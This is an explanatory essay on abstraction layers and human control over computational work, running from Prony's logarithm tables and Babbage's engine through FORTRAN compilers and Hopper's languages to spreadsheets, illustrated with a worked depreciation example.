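# Abstraction layers in computing and human control over work

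## Control over calculation before computers

An abstraction layer is an interface that lets a person use operations without seeing or performing the steps beneath it. A programmer can fetch a web page with one line of code without handling the signals on the cable, and an office worker can add numbers in a spreadsheet without carrying digits. Computing has grown largely by stacking these layers. Programming languages sit over machine instructions, spreadsheets and accounting packages sit over programming languages, and the newest systems accept requests in ordinary English. At each layer, people state more of what they want and do less of it themselves. The question of whether they also lose control over the work is older than the computer. It is harder than it looks because "control" covers several things that can change independently.

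Rieder (2025), in *What is digital about abstraction?*, explains the mechanism as information hiding. Someone builds a simpler structure on top of a more complicated one, keeping the functions of the lower level available but hiding the technical detail of how they work. Users need to know only the interface, at least until a hidden detail affects their work, which programmers call a leak. An instruction can still be precise when the detail is hidden. A command such as "print these two words" has one fixed meaning, even though the person who types it could not list the machine operations that follow.

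A printed table of logarithms fits the definition of an abstraction layer, even though it uses no electricity. To multiply two large numbers, a navigator looked up the logarithm of each, added them, and looked up which number had that sum as its logarithm. This replaced long multiplication with one addition, and the navigator did not need to know how the entries had been calculated. Rieder grants that hidden workings are common outside computing, as in a car engine, but argues that software layers can be stacked to a depth with no equivalent in physical things.

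Abstraction, which hides steps, differs from automation, in which a machine does the step, and from delegation, in which someone else chooses the step. A logarithm table hides steps without a machine. A desk adding machine automates the carrying of digits, while the clerk still chooses every sum. A clerk who follows a written procedure line by line performs every step, but the procedure's writer chose them. In practice the three ideas overlap. In *Climbing the Ladder of Abstraction*, a designer's talk on software interfaces, Wattenberger (2023) points out that a tool that extends a person's abilities usually does so by automating many small tasks inside a larger one.

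Control can be divided in a similar way, into three kinds. Control over the steps is the ability to choose and carry out each operation. Control over the result is the ability to specify an outcome, predict it, check it and correct it. Control over the goal is the authority to decide what work to do and whether to do it at all. A taxi passenger, for example, chooses the destination and can tell on arrival whether the driver found it, but does not drive.

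It also matters who has control. The worker does the job and the manager assigns it, but both rely on a table, form or machine designed by a toolmaker who may be long dead. The German media theorist Friedrich Kittler saw abstraction mainly as a way to take control of the machine away from its user. Rieder thinks this complaint may be idealistic or even elitist, but he accepts a weaker version, that the people who build the lower layers influence, but don't determine, what happens in the layers above.

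### One machine in a hand-kept ledger

A bookkeeping example shows how the kinds of control divide when people calculate by hand. A firm buys a machine on 1 April for €12,000 and expects to use it for five years. The bookkeeper spreads the cost over those sixty months, which accountants call depreciation, because the machine will earn money throughout them and charging the whole price to April would understate that month's profit. With equal instalments and no resale value at the end, the charge is 12,000 ÷ 60 = €200 a month. The charge for the first calendar year, from April to December, is 9 × 200 = €1,800.

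The tax rule in this example instead lets the firm deduct 25% of the machine's remaining value each year, with a full year's deduction in the year of purchase. The firm deducts €3,000 in year one and 25% of the remaining €9,000, or €2,250, in year two.

| End of year | Charge in the books | Value in the books | Tax deduction | Value for tax | Gap between the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,800 | €10,200 | €3,000 | €9,000 | €1,200 |
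| 2 | €2,400 | €7,800 | €2,250 | €6,750 | €1,050 |

The gap narrows in year two because the books now include a full twelve months' charge while the tax deduction has started to fall, and by the end of year four it has changed sign. Both columns are correct, because one is for working out the firm's profit and the other its tax bill. A bookkeeper who puts €3,000 in the profit account has done the arithmetic correctly but for the wrong purpose.

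To record the year's depreciation by hand, the bookkeeper first writes the amount and the reason in the journal, a dated record of transactions. The bookkeeper then copies the entry into the ledger, which has a page for each account. Under double entry, every transaction goes into at least two accounts, with equal totals on the left (debit) and the right (credit). Here the bookkeeper debits "Depreciation expense" with €1,800, which reduces the year's profit, and credits "Accumulated depreciation" with €1,800, which reduces the machine's value in the books.

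The duplication is useful at the end of the period, when the bookkeeper draws up a trial balance, a list of every account with its balance, debits in one column and credits in the other. If every entry had two equal sides, the columns have equal totals. Suppose the bookkeeper posted the €1,800 expense but forgot the matching credit. Debits now exceed credits by €1,800, and the size of the difference helps the bookkeeper find the error. If the credit went into the debit column by mistake, the difference is €3,600, twice the amount. If the bookkeeper wrote 8,100 for 1,800 on one side only, the difference is €6,300. Swapping two digits always produces a difference divisible by nine, which an experienced clerk knows to look for.

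But the trial balance tests only whether two totals agree. If the bookkeeper forgets the depreciation entry, both columns are €1,800 short and still agree. They also agree if the bookkeeper charges a full year by mistake (€2,400 on both sides), records the expense under "Repairs" instead of "Depreciation", enters the same transaction twice, or makes two errors that cancel out. They agree even if the machine wears out after three years, because the five-year life was an estimate, which addition can't test. To find these errors, a person has to go back to the invoice, redo the division, and ask whether the entry makes sense.

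Wattenberger shows her audience old handwritten account pages, full of crossings-out and ink blots, as a sign of how tedious the work was, and no doubt it was. The crossings-out also recorded what someone first wrote and what they changed it to, in a form that any other trained clerk could follow.

So the bookkeeper controls nearly all of the steps and much of the result, but other people control the goal. The owner decided to buy the machine and probably settled on five years, and a legislature chose the 25%. Even the layout of the accounts was a convention the bookkeeper had learned. This is about as much control as a worker doing calculation for someone else ever had, and many had far less.

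### Prony's factory for logarithms

In October 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony became director of the Bureau du Cadastre, the state's new land-survey office. France was adopting decimal measures, including for angles, so the existing trigonometric tables could not be used with the new units. In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, a notice he read to the Academy of Sciences in 1824, Prony recalled that he could not hope to live long enough to finish new tables by the old methods. Then, in a bookshop, he opened Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* at the passage on pin-making. Smith describes how workers make far more pins when each performs one small operation than when each makes whole pins, and Prony decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way.

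Prony divided his staff into three groups. Four or five mathematicians of high standing chose the formulas. Seven or eight experienced calculators used the formulas to work out starting numbers, which they wrote along the top row of large ruled sheets. Then seventy or eighty people filled in the ninety-nine rows below by addition and subtraction alone. These adders had to know the first two rules of arithmetic and write figures legibly. Each did 900 to 1,000 operations a day, and almost none, Prony said, had any theoretical idea of what the work was for. Of some 2.3 million numbers in the finished tables, at most 1% came directly from formulas, and the adders produced the rest.

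The method of differences made this possible. The English mathematician Charles Babbage, who took a close interest in Prony's project, explained it in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) with a table of squares. The differences between the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the differences between those are always 2. Given only the starting numbers 1, 3 and 2, a person who has never heard of squares can add 2 to 3 to get the next difference, 5, then add the differences to a running total (1 + 3 = 4, 4 + 5 = 9), and continue the table indefinitely. The adder does the same work for logarithms, but these need more columns of differences, and the final differences change slowly instead of staying constant, so the calculators had to supply new starting values at regular intervals.

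In this scheme, an error carries into later entries. If an adder working on the squares writes a difference of 8 instead of 7, the next entries come out as 17, 27 and 39 instead of 16, 25 and 36, each further off than the one before. The adder does not know what the column represents and so cannot tell that 27 should be 25. The people above therefore did the checking, and according to Babbage they could verify the sheets without repeating or even examining all of the work. Prony reported that his staff did every calculation twice.

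Prony's adders worked entirely by hand, without machines. They had no control over the goal and almost none over the result, and they could only carry out the steps in the order laid down. To Prony and his mathematicians, the adders were a hidden layer that took in a formula and returned a finished table. Many of the adders did gain safety from the work. Prony recalled with satisfaction that people from very different walks of life had found refuge in his workshop during the Terror.

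He also noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors tended to come from the adders who knew least, which Babbage thought remarkable enough to repeat. Neither man gives a count of errors, and the observation makes the manager's own system look good. It may still be true, because someone who understands the series might be tempted to take short cuts, though nobody seems to have tested that explanation.

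Other parts of Prony's story are more doubtful. The workforce grew as he retold it, and by 1832 he was claiming between 150 and 200 people. Peaucelle (2012), in *Le détail du calendrier de calcul des tables de Prony*, checked the bureau's payrolls and printing invoices and found eight mathematicians who worked for about a year and fourteen calculators who worked for seven months. At roughly 200 finished values per person per day, a staff of that size could just about have produced the 410,000 values required. One of the calculators, Louis Saget, cited the same rate when he asked for a raise in 1795. He was earning 2,600 francs while others earned 3,400, and Prony settled on 3,000.

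The archives also give a different picture of the double calculation. In March 1795, when the large tables were supposedly complete, the mathematicians Lagrange and Laplace asked for a pocket edition. Prony was ordered to copy it from the large tables, but he had his staff compute it afresh. He wrote that this took nine days and produced no errors. Peaucelle puts it at about forty days and describes a manuscript with many corrections, a good number of them in the third or fourth digit, where an error would matter to anyone using the table. These corrections cast doubt on the large tables as well. The bureau calculated those a second time only after this, from October 1795 to December 1797.

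Printing also introduced errors. Peaucelle counts 13 typesetting mistakes in 7,700 digits on the only surviving printed page of the large tables, and he estimates that a complete edition would have contained around 20,000. The printer stopped when the paper currency collapsed, and the work stayed in manuscript.

The state had set up the bureau to establish objective rules for a land tax, which required working out the net yield of land across the country. Nobody knew how to do that. Peaucelle argues that Prony substituted more achievable aims, above all the tables, which interested him personally. In his 1824 notice, Prony wrote that the government had commissioned the tables and demanded the greatest monument to calculation ever executed. But the documents show that he described the project himself in December 1793 and received the order for it the following May. Both accounts may be partly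 true, since Prony also remembered detailed instructions from Lazare Carnot, a member of the governing Committee of Public Safety, who may have encouraged him before anything was written down. When Napoleon closed the bureau in 1802, it had done practically nothing about the tax. Ministers had the right to set the bureau's purpose, but Prony, an expert whose work they could not easily judge, had a great deal of influence over it. Economists would later describe this as a split between formal and real authority.

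### From human computers to Babbage's engine

One lesson Babbage took from Prony was about wages. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, he wrote that dividing work by difficulty allows an employer to buy exactly the amount of skill that each process needs. He calculated that ten people working at different rates of pay made a pound of pins for about 1s. 1d. in labour. If the best-paid of them had done everything just as fast at his own rate, the labour would have cost about 3s. 10d., so the saving in this comparison comes entirely from lower wages. By the same reasoning, it is wasteful to have an accomplished mathematician do sums, and Prony's scheme avoided this. Babbage also reported, from evidence to a parliamentary committee, that watchmaking had 102 separate branches and that only the watch-finisher, who put the parts together, could work in any branch besides his own. In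 the 1970s, Harry Braverman built much of his theory of deskilling on Babbage's principle of dividing work by skill.

Babbage's other lesson was that a machine could do the adding. He remarked that the adders' share of the work "may almost be termed mechanical", and he wanted to make it fully mechanical. To convince general readers, he asked them to imagine three clocks side by side, linked so that each stroke of one moves the hand of the next forward by one division. If the hands start at 1, 3 and 2, and the strings that make the clocks strike are pulled in the right order, the first clock strikes the square numbers. His difference engine did this with columns of wheels. Prony's mathematicians had already done the intellectual part of the automation by reducing the job to additions in a fixed order, so the method was the same whether a person or a wheel did the adding.

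In an open letter to the chemist Humphry Davy in 1822, Babbage estimated that with an engine, a project like Prony's would need twelve human calculators instead of ninety-six. He relied on the French account of the numbers. If the payrolls are right, the engine would have replaced only about fourteen adders, so his argument still holds but the saving would have been much smaller.

In the letter, Babbage also proposed a way to catch errors, which was to compare the last number on each page with a value that someone had calculated separately beforehand. If the two agreed, he held, the whole page must be right. If they disagreed, it would hardly be worth looking for the cause, since the engine could run the page again. A bookkeeper whose trial balance is out by €6,300 has to find the mistake, but Babbage's superintendent could correct the result without knowing what went wrong. This is real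 control over the result with none over the steps, and it depends on having one number from an independent source.

Users of printed tables often had no such number. A friend of Babbage's, a skilled astronomer, had corrected more than 500 errors in his copy of tables published by the French Board of Longitude, and when the two men leafed through it together they soon found another. Babbage wrote that such errors were especially dangerous because "independent computers using the same tables will agree in the same errors." Two careful people could work separately, get the same answer and both be wrong, because comparing answers checked only the steps they had performed themselves, not the work of whoever made the tables.

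For more than a century, the word "computer" meant a person who did calculations. In 1912 the astronomer Ernest W. Brown observed that scientists with large problems now turned their calculations over to professional computers, and wanted better tables and machines to save time and money, as a business would. In January 1938 the Mathematical Tables Project began work in the United States as part of the Works Progress Administration, the federal job-creation programme. Gertrude Blanch led the mathematics, and a staff of computers calculated tables of higher functions that they had no part in choosing. Calculating machines were on sale by then, but the programme existed to give work to the unemployed, so people still did much of the arithmetic by hand.

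## Compilers and high-level languages

When electronic computers took over the arithmetic from human computers, someone still had to write out every step. A processor can carry out only a small set of operations, such as fetching a number from memory or dividing one number by another. Each operation has a numeric code, and a program written in these codes is called machine code. Assembly language uses short names in place of the numbers, and a program called an assembler translates each name into its number. The table uses an imaginary processor to work out the monthly charge on the €12,000 machine from the ledger example.

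| Machine code | Assembly language | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 05 210 | LOAD COST | The processor fetches 12,000 from memory location 210 |
| 08 211 | DIVIDE TERM | It divides by the 60 in location 211 |
| 12 212 | STORE CHARGE | It puts the answer, 200, in location 212 |

An assembly programmer doesn't have to remember that location 210 holds the cost, but still chooses all three steps. In FORTRAN, which IBM released in 1957 for its 704 computer, the programmer writes CHARGE = COST/TERM and a compiler chooses the steps. A compiler is a program that translates a high-level language, one designed for stating the problem, into machine code.

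A compiler first splits the text into names and symbols and checks that they fit the language's grammar. It works out the order of operations, so that in A + B*C the multiplication comes before the addition. Then it gives each name a place in memory, picks the instructions, looks for ways to save time, and writes out the machine code together with any ready-made routines the program needs, such as one for square roots.

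*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber et al., 1957) describes how the original compiler translated a program in six sections. Early sections translated the formulas and loops as if the IBM 704 had an unlimited supply of index registers, the small counters a processor uses to step through a list. A later section estimated which parts of the program would run most often by simulating a run, using random numbers to choose a path at each branch. The compiler then fitted the program to the 704's three actual index registers and kept the extra work this caused out of the busiest parts.

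In one of the team's examples, the programmer wrote a formula for the root of a quadratic equation that contained B/2.0 twice, once squared. The compiler produced code that did the division only once and squared the result by multiplying it by itself, which was quicker than calling the general routine for powers. The programmer still controlled the formula but left the compiler to decide how to calculate it.

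### The dispute over automatic programming

Grace Hopper, who had programmed the Harvard Mark I for the US Navy during the war, later had to program a computer in octal, which uses eight digits instead of ten. In her *Keynote Address* (1978) to a conference on the history of programming languages, Hopper recalled that she became so good at octal arithmetic that her chequebook stopped balancing. Three months later her brother, a banker, worked out that she had sometimes subtracted in octal.

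Programmers on the Mark I saved time by copying tested pieces of code, called subroutines, from each other's notebooks. On later machines they also had to add a fixed amount to every memory address in the copied code, because the code now sat in a different place in memory. They made many mistakes, and Hopper remembered someone copying a B as 13. Like Babbage, who had wanted to remove the same kinds of copying and adding errors from printed tables, Hopper gave the job to a machine. Between October 1951 and May 1952 she wrote A-0, a program that fetched subroutines from a library, adjusted their addresses and joined them together. She called it a compiler because people compile things from a library, though it did much less than a modern one. When she presented *Education of a Computer* (1952) at a conference in Pittsburgh, she took 200 copies of the paper and brought 100 home.

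People told Grace Hopper that a computer could only do arithmetic and could not write a program, because it lacked human imagination and dexterity. She answered that a human had already put the dexterity into the translating program, and that she could make a computer do anything she could completely define.

In December 1953 Hopper proposed that businesses should write their data-processing programs in English statements. Her team had studied about 500 such programs and found that some thirty verbs could describe what they did. The objection was that computers couldn't understand English. Hopper said that she had never expected a computer to understand anything, only to compare patterns of bits. The team built a small pilot compiler and, to strengthen their request for a large budget, replaced the English words with French and then German ones and offered to run those versions too. The managers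 were appalled, because it seemed obvious to them that an American computer could not understand French or German. The team spent four months assuring them that it would use only English. The language became FLOW-MATIC, one of the main sources for the business language COBOL.

John Backus, who led the FORTRAN team at IBM, had more sympathy with the doubters. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981), he wrote that programmers in the early 1950s "rightly regarded their work as a complex, creative art". They had to work around machines that lacked basic operations, and their experience with "automatic programming", the term then used for any system that took over part of the coding, was poor. These systems slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten. Some promoters claimed the systems had almost human abilities to understand the user's needs, but a closer look often showed a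 clumsy program full of exceptions.

The 704's new hardware made it harder to write a compiler that was efficient enough. Earlier computers had no built-in floating-point arithmetic, which handles numbers with fractions, so programs spent most of their time in slow routines that imitated it, and a little waste elsewhere was hardly noticeable. The 704 did this arithmetic in hardware, about ten times faster, so any waste that a compiler introduced would be obvious.

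Backus's case to IBM was mostly about money. The programmers at a computer centre cost at least as much as the computer, and debugging took up between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. If a centre spent $100 on programmers and $100 on the computer, and half the machine time went on debugging, programming and debugging cost $150 of the $200 total, or three-quarters. As computers got cheaper, that share would rise.

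John Backus believed that customers might well reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-coded ones. When he and two colleagues gave talks to firms that had ordered an IBM 704, most listeners didn't believe that a compiler could produce efficient code. He told them the compiler would be ready in about six months, and the estimate stayed at six months for the next two years.

### How fast the compiled programs ran

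When the compiler was finished, Backus and colleagues described one use of it. A programmer took a one-day course, spent some time with the manual, and wrote a program in four hours, using 47 FORTRAN statements. The 704 compiled them in six minutes into about 1,000 instructions. The output was wrong, so he studied it, traced the error to one of his statements, rewrote that statement and recompiled. He estimated that coding by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown amount of debugging, and would not have made the program appreciably faster. The team admitted that one case chosen by a system's developers is seldom a good measure of its usefulness.

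Better evidence came a year later in Backus's *Automatic Programming* (1958), which reported that users had found compiled programs ran at about the same speed as hand-coded ones. The Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract, had kept careful records of its costs, and a debugged instruction cost it about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as with hand coding. Backus noted that the two kinds of program were about the same length, so the lower cost per instruction did not come from the compiler padding its programs with extra instructions.

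All of this evidence comes from IBM and its customers, and Backus bases the claim of equal speed on users' experience, without giving timings. The customers' use of FORTRAN is more convincing, since they were paying for the machine time and many were sceptical at first. In an April 1958 survey of twenty-six installations, over half used FORTRAN for more than half of their problems. Later that year, the compiler was thought to be producing more than half of all the instructions for the sixty-six 704s then equipped to use it.

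Translation was slow. Backus and Heising (1964) report in *FORTRAN* that the compiler needed about a minute for a program consisting of the single word STOP, and after that produced about 100 instructions a minute. In the *Transcript of Question and Answer Section*, a user at General Motors Research recalled that the cost of compiling and recompiling typically ruled out programs of more than 300 to 400 statements. The next version, FORTRAN II, largely removed this limit by letting programmers compile a program in pieces.

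### Why programmers don't read the output

Backus recalled that the people who built the compiler were astonished by the first fragments of code it produced. The code contained jumps that matched no statement in the original program, and the same loop statement might produce no instructions in one place and many in another. Someone on the team could always explain a given change, because each part of the compiler had an author who knew how it worked. Ordinary users couldn't ask that author, so they needed other reasons to trust the code.

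High-level languages preserve the programmer's control mainly because each statement has a defined meaning. The 51-page FORTRAN manual of 1956 set out what every statement must do, whichever instructions the compiler used to do it. A programmer can therefore predict the result from the text of the program. In *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, Loukides (2024) points out that when a C or Python program misbehaves today, the programmer is far more likely to have misunderstood a detail of the language than to have found a fault in the compiler. He borrows Kevlin Henney's phrase "repository of determinism" for the level at which people can read exactly what the computer will do.

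Translation is also deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. A programmer can therefore reproduce a fault, change one line, and see whether the fault goes away. Loukides argues that without determinism nobody could debug a program or build a business on it. The program's defined behaviour has to stay the same, but the exact instructions matter less. The first FORTRAN compiler, for example, used random numbers in deciding where to load the index registers, which affected a program's speed but not its answers.

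Everyone who uses a compiler also helps to test it. Through the summer of 1957, customers all over the country reported faults to the FORTRAN team by telegram, letter and phone. The team traced each fault and mailed correction cards to every installation, so every customer got the fix for a fault that one had found. In the late 1960s the US Navy, which owned many makes of computer and wanted the same answers from all of them, had Hopper's group build a set of programs to check COBOL compilers against the standard. She called them the first software for checking software.

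Programmers can work at a lower level when they need to. The FORTRAN compiler could print its output in symbolic form, which programmers could then change by hand. IBM also sent each installation a listing of the entire compiler, four or five inches thick, which users called the "Tome". FORTRAN II programs could call hand-written machine-code routines, and FORTRAN III let programmers mix machine instructions with ordinary statements. But those instructions worked only on the 704 and closely related machines, and FORTRAN III fell out of use along with the 704.

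This last safeguard has weakened. Loukides calls assembly language the "court of last resort" for early programmers whose compilers had bugs, but very few people now need to know it. Modern processors also reorder instructions and start some before it is clear whether the results will be needed, so machine code is much harder to follow than it was in the 1960s. Most programmers now depend on a few specialists to work at the lower level for them.

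### A depreciation charge in FORTRAN

Suppose the firm buys another machine for €10,000, again with a life of sixty months. A bookkeeper would charge €166.67 a month for fifty-nine months and the remaining €166.47 in the last one. A programmer writes MONTH = COST/LIFE, which looks like the earlier formula with different names. But in FORTRAN, variables whose names begin with I, J, K, L, M or N hold whole numbers unless the programmer declares otherwise. MONTH begins with M, so under FORTRAN 77 and later standards the computer drops the fraction and stores 166. Over sixty months the firm charges €9,960 and never depreciates the other €40.

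The error would not show up in a test on the first machine, whose monthly charge is a whole number, or in the trial balance.

The 1957 language didn't allow this line because LIFE also begins with one of the six letters, which made it a whole-number variable, and programmers could not divide a number with a fraction by one. Backus explained that his team had considered allowing such mixtures, but felt that users should know when the compiler converted one kind of number into another, and that the surest way was to make them request the conversion. Later versions allowed the mixture, which saved some typing but no longer alerted programmers to the conversion.

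Still, the rule is in the manual, and the error is the same every time. Anyone who checks the result for the €10,000 machine with a calculator will notice the missing 67 cents, and can trace them to one line and fix it permanently by declaring that MONTH may hold a fraction. In newer versions of the language, the statement IMPLICIT NONE turns off the naming rule and makes the compiler reject any name the programmer hasn't declared. The programmer can therefore recover full control over the result without controlling the individual steps.

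A handful of people at IBM chose the naming rule, and by Backus's account they made the language up as they went along. They had no idea that anyone would use languages almost identical to it on more than one IBM computer. By 1981 he thought it unfortunate that FORTRAN and its successors had dominated programmers' thinking for twenty years. He complained that these languages kept people busy with memory addresses and single numbers when they should have been thinking about the overall result.

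### Leaks, bugs and a hidden back door

Joel Spolsky, a software developer, argued in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002) that all non-trivial abstractions leak to some degree. In one of his examples, a program can go through a large table of numbers row by row or column by column and get the same answer, but one direction may be far slower because of how the computer arranges its memory. FORTRAN had this kind of leak from the start. Its compiler produced its best code only for loops written with the DO statement, so anyone who wanted a fast program had to know something about how the compiler worked. Spolsky concluded that abstractions save people time when working but not when learning.

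Most of these leaks only waste time, but the missing €40 is worse because it changes the answer. It occurs because the hardware handles whole numbers and fractions differently, and the programmer has to know this even though the formula doesn't show it.

Compilers can also make mistakes. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs, each with only one correct result under the rules of the language. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. They reported hundreds of previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. The method can't detect an error that all the compilers share, which was also Babbage's worry about people who use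 the same faulty tables.

The results show that compilers cannot be trusted completely, though random programs use the language in stranger ways than people do and so reach faults that most users would never meet. The results also depend on the language's defined meaning, without which the researchers could not have called any answer wrong and the compilers' developers would have had nothing to fix.

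In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described how an attacker could use a compiler to hide a secret password. The attacker alters the compiler so that it adds this password whenever it translates the program that checks passwords. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code, the text its programmers wrote, can find the alteration, so the attacker adds another, which makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translates its own source code. The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes both alterations from the source. From then on, the corrupted compiler puts them back whenever it translates the clean source, and neither the compiler's source code nor the password program's shows any trace of the attack.

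Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust code they did not entirely create themselves. In practice nobody creates all of it, so trusting a compiler partly means trusting the people who supply it. David A. Wheeler later developed a partial remedy, which is to rebuild the suspect compiler from its source using a second, independent compiler and compare the final versions bit by bit. The check works only if compilation is deterministic. Like Babbage's comparison of the last number on a page, it also needs something from an independent source.

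### Programs in English

Hopper's managers thought that a program in English would need a computer that understood English. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra objected to programming in natural language for a different reason. In a note from the late 1970s, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, he argued that formal notation helps the person who writes it. Mathematics progressed slowly while people had to express it in words, he wrote, and symbols later let schoolchildren do what had once taken genius. The few simple rules of a formal language exclude much of the nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary speech. He also doubted that natural language would save work, because the machine would have to do more to interpret looser instructions, and people might also have to do more to make themselves clear.

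Hopper had a good answer to part of Dijkstra's objection. Few of the business people she worked with had mathematical training, most of them thought in words, and she saw no sense in forcing everyone into the habits of mathematical logicians. But she and Dijkstra disagreed less than it seems, because he opposed giving up exact definitions and she never proposed doing so. FLOW-MATIC's verbs looked like English, but each had an exact definition. She insisted that FLOW-MATIC was a code and had never been a true language, which is why her team could replace every English word with a French one and get the same program.

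David Parnas, a Canadian software engineer, noted that people had often announced that computers would soon program themselves. In the 1940s "automatic programming" meant a machine that punched paper tape, and later it meant FORTRAN. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he called the term a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. On this view, the compiler never took over programming, because someone still had to state exactly what the computer should do. In *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers*, Hopper (1955) listed six stages of a job, from analysis to evaluation, and similarly held that the computer could not assist with analysis.

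In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that a program is really its programmers' understanding of it, which he called their theory. They know how each part relates to the outside world, why they wrote it that way, and how to change it without spoiling the design. In one of his cases, a group that wanted to extend a compiler had the full source code and documentation, and could ask its original developers for advice. But the group kept proposing patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, while the original developers saw at once how to make the same changes simply within the existing design. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up, even if computers continue to run it.

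His argument is hard to test, and plenty of programs have outlived their authors. But it does point to something a compiler can't preserve, which is what the programmers intended. A new programmer who reads MONTH = COST/LIFE can learn from the manual exactly what the line does. Only the people who wrote it would know whether the firm meant to charge whole euros and deal with the last €40 separately, or whether someone had picked an unlucky name.

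## Spreadsheets

Grace Hopper's business languages made programs easier for managers to read, but a firm still needed programmers to write them. In the 1970s, an accountant who wanted a new calculation could do it on paper or wait for the data-processing department, which ran the company's mainframe, to do it. The electronic spreadsheet let accountants and managers write their own rules and see the results immediately, but they also had to find their own mistakes.

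A spreadsheet is a grid of cells, each with an address, such as B2 for the second row of column B. A cell can hold a label, a number, or a formula that calculates a value from other cells. The sheet below lists what a small firm owns and works out the monthly depreciation. It gives the formulas, though the screen would normally show their results, 500 and 100.

| Row | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
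| 1 | Item | Cost (€) | Life (months) | Monthly charge (€) |
| 2 | Van | 24,000 | 48 | =B2/C2 |
| 3 | Computers | 3,600 | 36 | =B3/C3 |

On a second sheet, which the bookkeeper uses for the monthly accounts, one cell adds up the charges with SUM(D2:D3) and shows €600.

If the bookkeeper changes the van's life to 60 months, the program recalculates D2, which falls to €400, and then the total, which falls to €500. It has to recalculate D2 first because the total depends on it. Hackaday's *A Brief History of the Spreadsheet* (2025) notes that not all spreadsheet programs have recalculated cells in the right order. VisiCalc, the first to sell widely, went through the sheet row by row or column by column, so a formula that relied on a cell further along could show an out-of-date answer until the user recalculated again. Later programs follow the dependencies between cells instead. Unlike a FORTRAN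 programmer, who puts statements in the order the computer should carry them out, a spreadsheet user only states how each number depends on others.

Users rarely type every formula. If the bookkeeper copies =B2/C2 one row down, it becomes =B3/C3, because the program treats the addresses as positions relative to the formula. This adjustment causes errors when every row uses the same cell. Suppose F1 holds the 25% tax rate and the bookkeeper calculates the van's first-year deduction as =B2*F1. Copied down a row, the formula becomes =B3*F2, and if F2 is empty, the deduction for the computers is zero. The user has to write $F$1 to keep the address the same when the formula is copied.

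The journalist Steven Levy (1984), in *A spreadsheet way of knowledge*, traced the idea of the electronic spreadsheet to a Harvard Business School classroom in the spring of 1978. Dan Bricklin, a student who had worked as a programmer, had to project the finances of a company that was taking over another. On paper, changing one monthly expense meant recalculating every figure that depended on it. His teachers thought he was wasting his time, since managers had secretaries and accountants for such work. Bricklin and his friend Bob Frankston released VisiCalc for the Apple II in 1979.

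Frankston recalled in *Implementing VisiCalc* that he and Dan Bricklin were "illusionists synthesizing an experience", and that they modelled the program on a paper grid so that it wouldn't surprise anyone. Winograd (1996), in *The Spreadsheet*, thought VisiCalc's underlying idea was exceptionally durable, though he found nothing remarkable in its commands or display. Lotus 1-2-3 used the same idea on the IBM PC from 1983 and quickly overtook VisiCalc. Microsoft Excel, released in 1985, overtook 1-2-3 during the 1990s.

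### What people noticed in 1984

Don Jackson, an accountant in Cincinnati with forty to fifty clients, told Levy that a job that used to take him twenty hours now took fifteen minutes. To show a client what would happen if an interest rate rose from 15% to 18%, he could change one cell in a spreadsheet instead of redoing the whole sheet with a hand calculator and having an employee check the figures.

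People soon asked more of these "what if" questions because each one took so little time to answer. A staff member at the House Armed Services Committee said he used to have barely enough time to calculate the totals, but could now test the effect of ordering more or fewer tanks. A property investor was negotiating a lease that gave the landlord a share of his profits. He found a point at which a higher rent would reduce what he paid overall, but the landlord, who had no spreadsheet, didn't notice.

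Spreadsheets also changed who could do the calculation. The chief financial officer of the Connecticut Mutual insurance company had been asking his experts for information they struggled to provide. He took an Apple computer and VisiCalc home for the weekend and on Monday showed them how he had got it himself. The experts came to learn VisiCalc the following week. Managers like him already decided the goal of a calculation, and now they could also directly control its rules.

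These stories come from enthusiasts, and Levy did not measure anything. He was also uneasy about how people used spreadsheets. Frankston told him that people who would once have guessed now felt obliged to "run the numbers", and that it was hard to raise a vague doubt against someone who had a spreadsheet. Levy described a restaurant owner whose projections suggested that he would earn nearly as much by putting his money in a fund. The owner kept the restaurant because he loved it, but Levy thought a corporate executive might not dare to ignore the figures.

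Levy's most important complaint was that spreadsheets hid their formulas behind their results. In the mainframe models he knew, the formulas and results appeared in separate places. Mitch Kapor, who ran Lotus, admitted that people who saw only the finished numbers couldn't work out which rules had produced them and had to be told. This was true of a printout, but on screen a user could move the cursor to any cell and read its formula, one cell at a time. People who were shown a spreadsheet in a meeting therefore had to trust rules that its builders could check.

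### A total that misses a row

On 1 April the firm buys the €12,000 machine described in the ledger example. The bookkeeper enters it in row 4 of the sheet, copies the formula down, and sees the correct charge of €200. But the total on the second sheet still adds only D2 and D3, so it shows €600 instead of €800.

The program would have widened the range if the bookkeeper had inserted the new row between the van and the computers, but it does not do so for a row typed below the end of the range. Excel can put a small green triangle on a total that leaves out neighbouring numbers, but it checks the cells next to the total, and this total is on another sheet. The bookkeeper gets no warning and posts €600 to both sides of the ledger, so the trial balance agrees. By the end of December the firm has undercharged depreciation by 9 × €200 = €1,800 and overstated its profit by the same amount.

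Every formula here is simple and calculates exactly what is written in it. The bookkeeper can find the mistake by clicking on the total and seeing that the range stops at row 3, then fix it by changing one digit. The bookkeeper can also catch it without reading formulas, by comparing the sheet with an independent record. The ledger accounts show that the firm's equipment cost €39,600. If the bookkeeper totals the cost column over the same two rows, the result is €27,600, and the €12,000 difference leads the bookkeeper to the machine.

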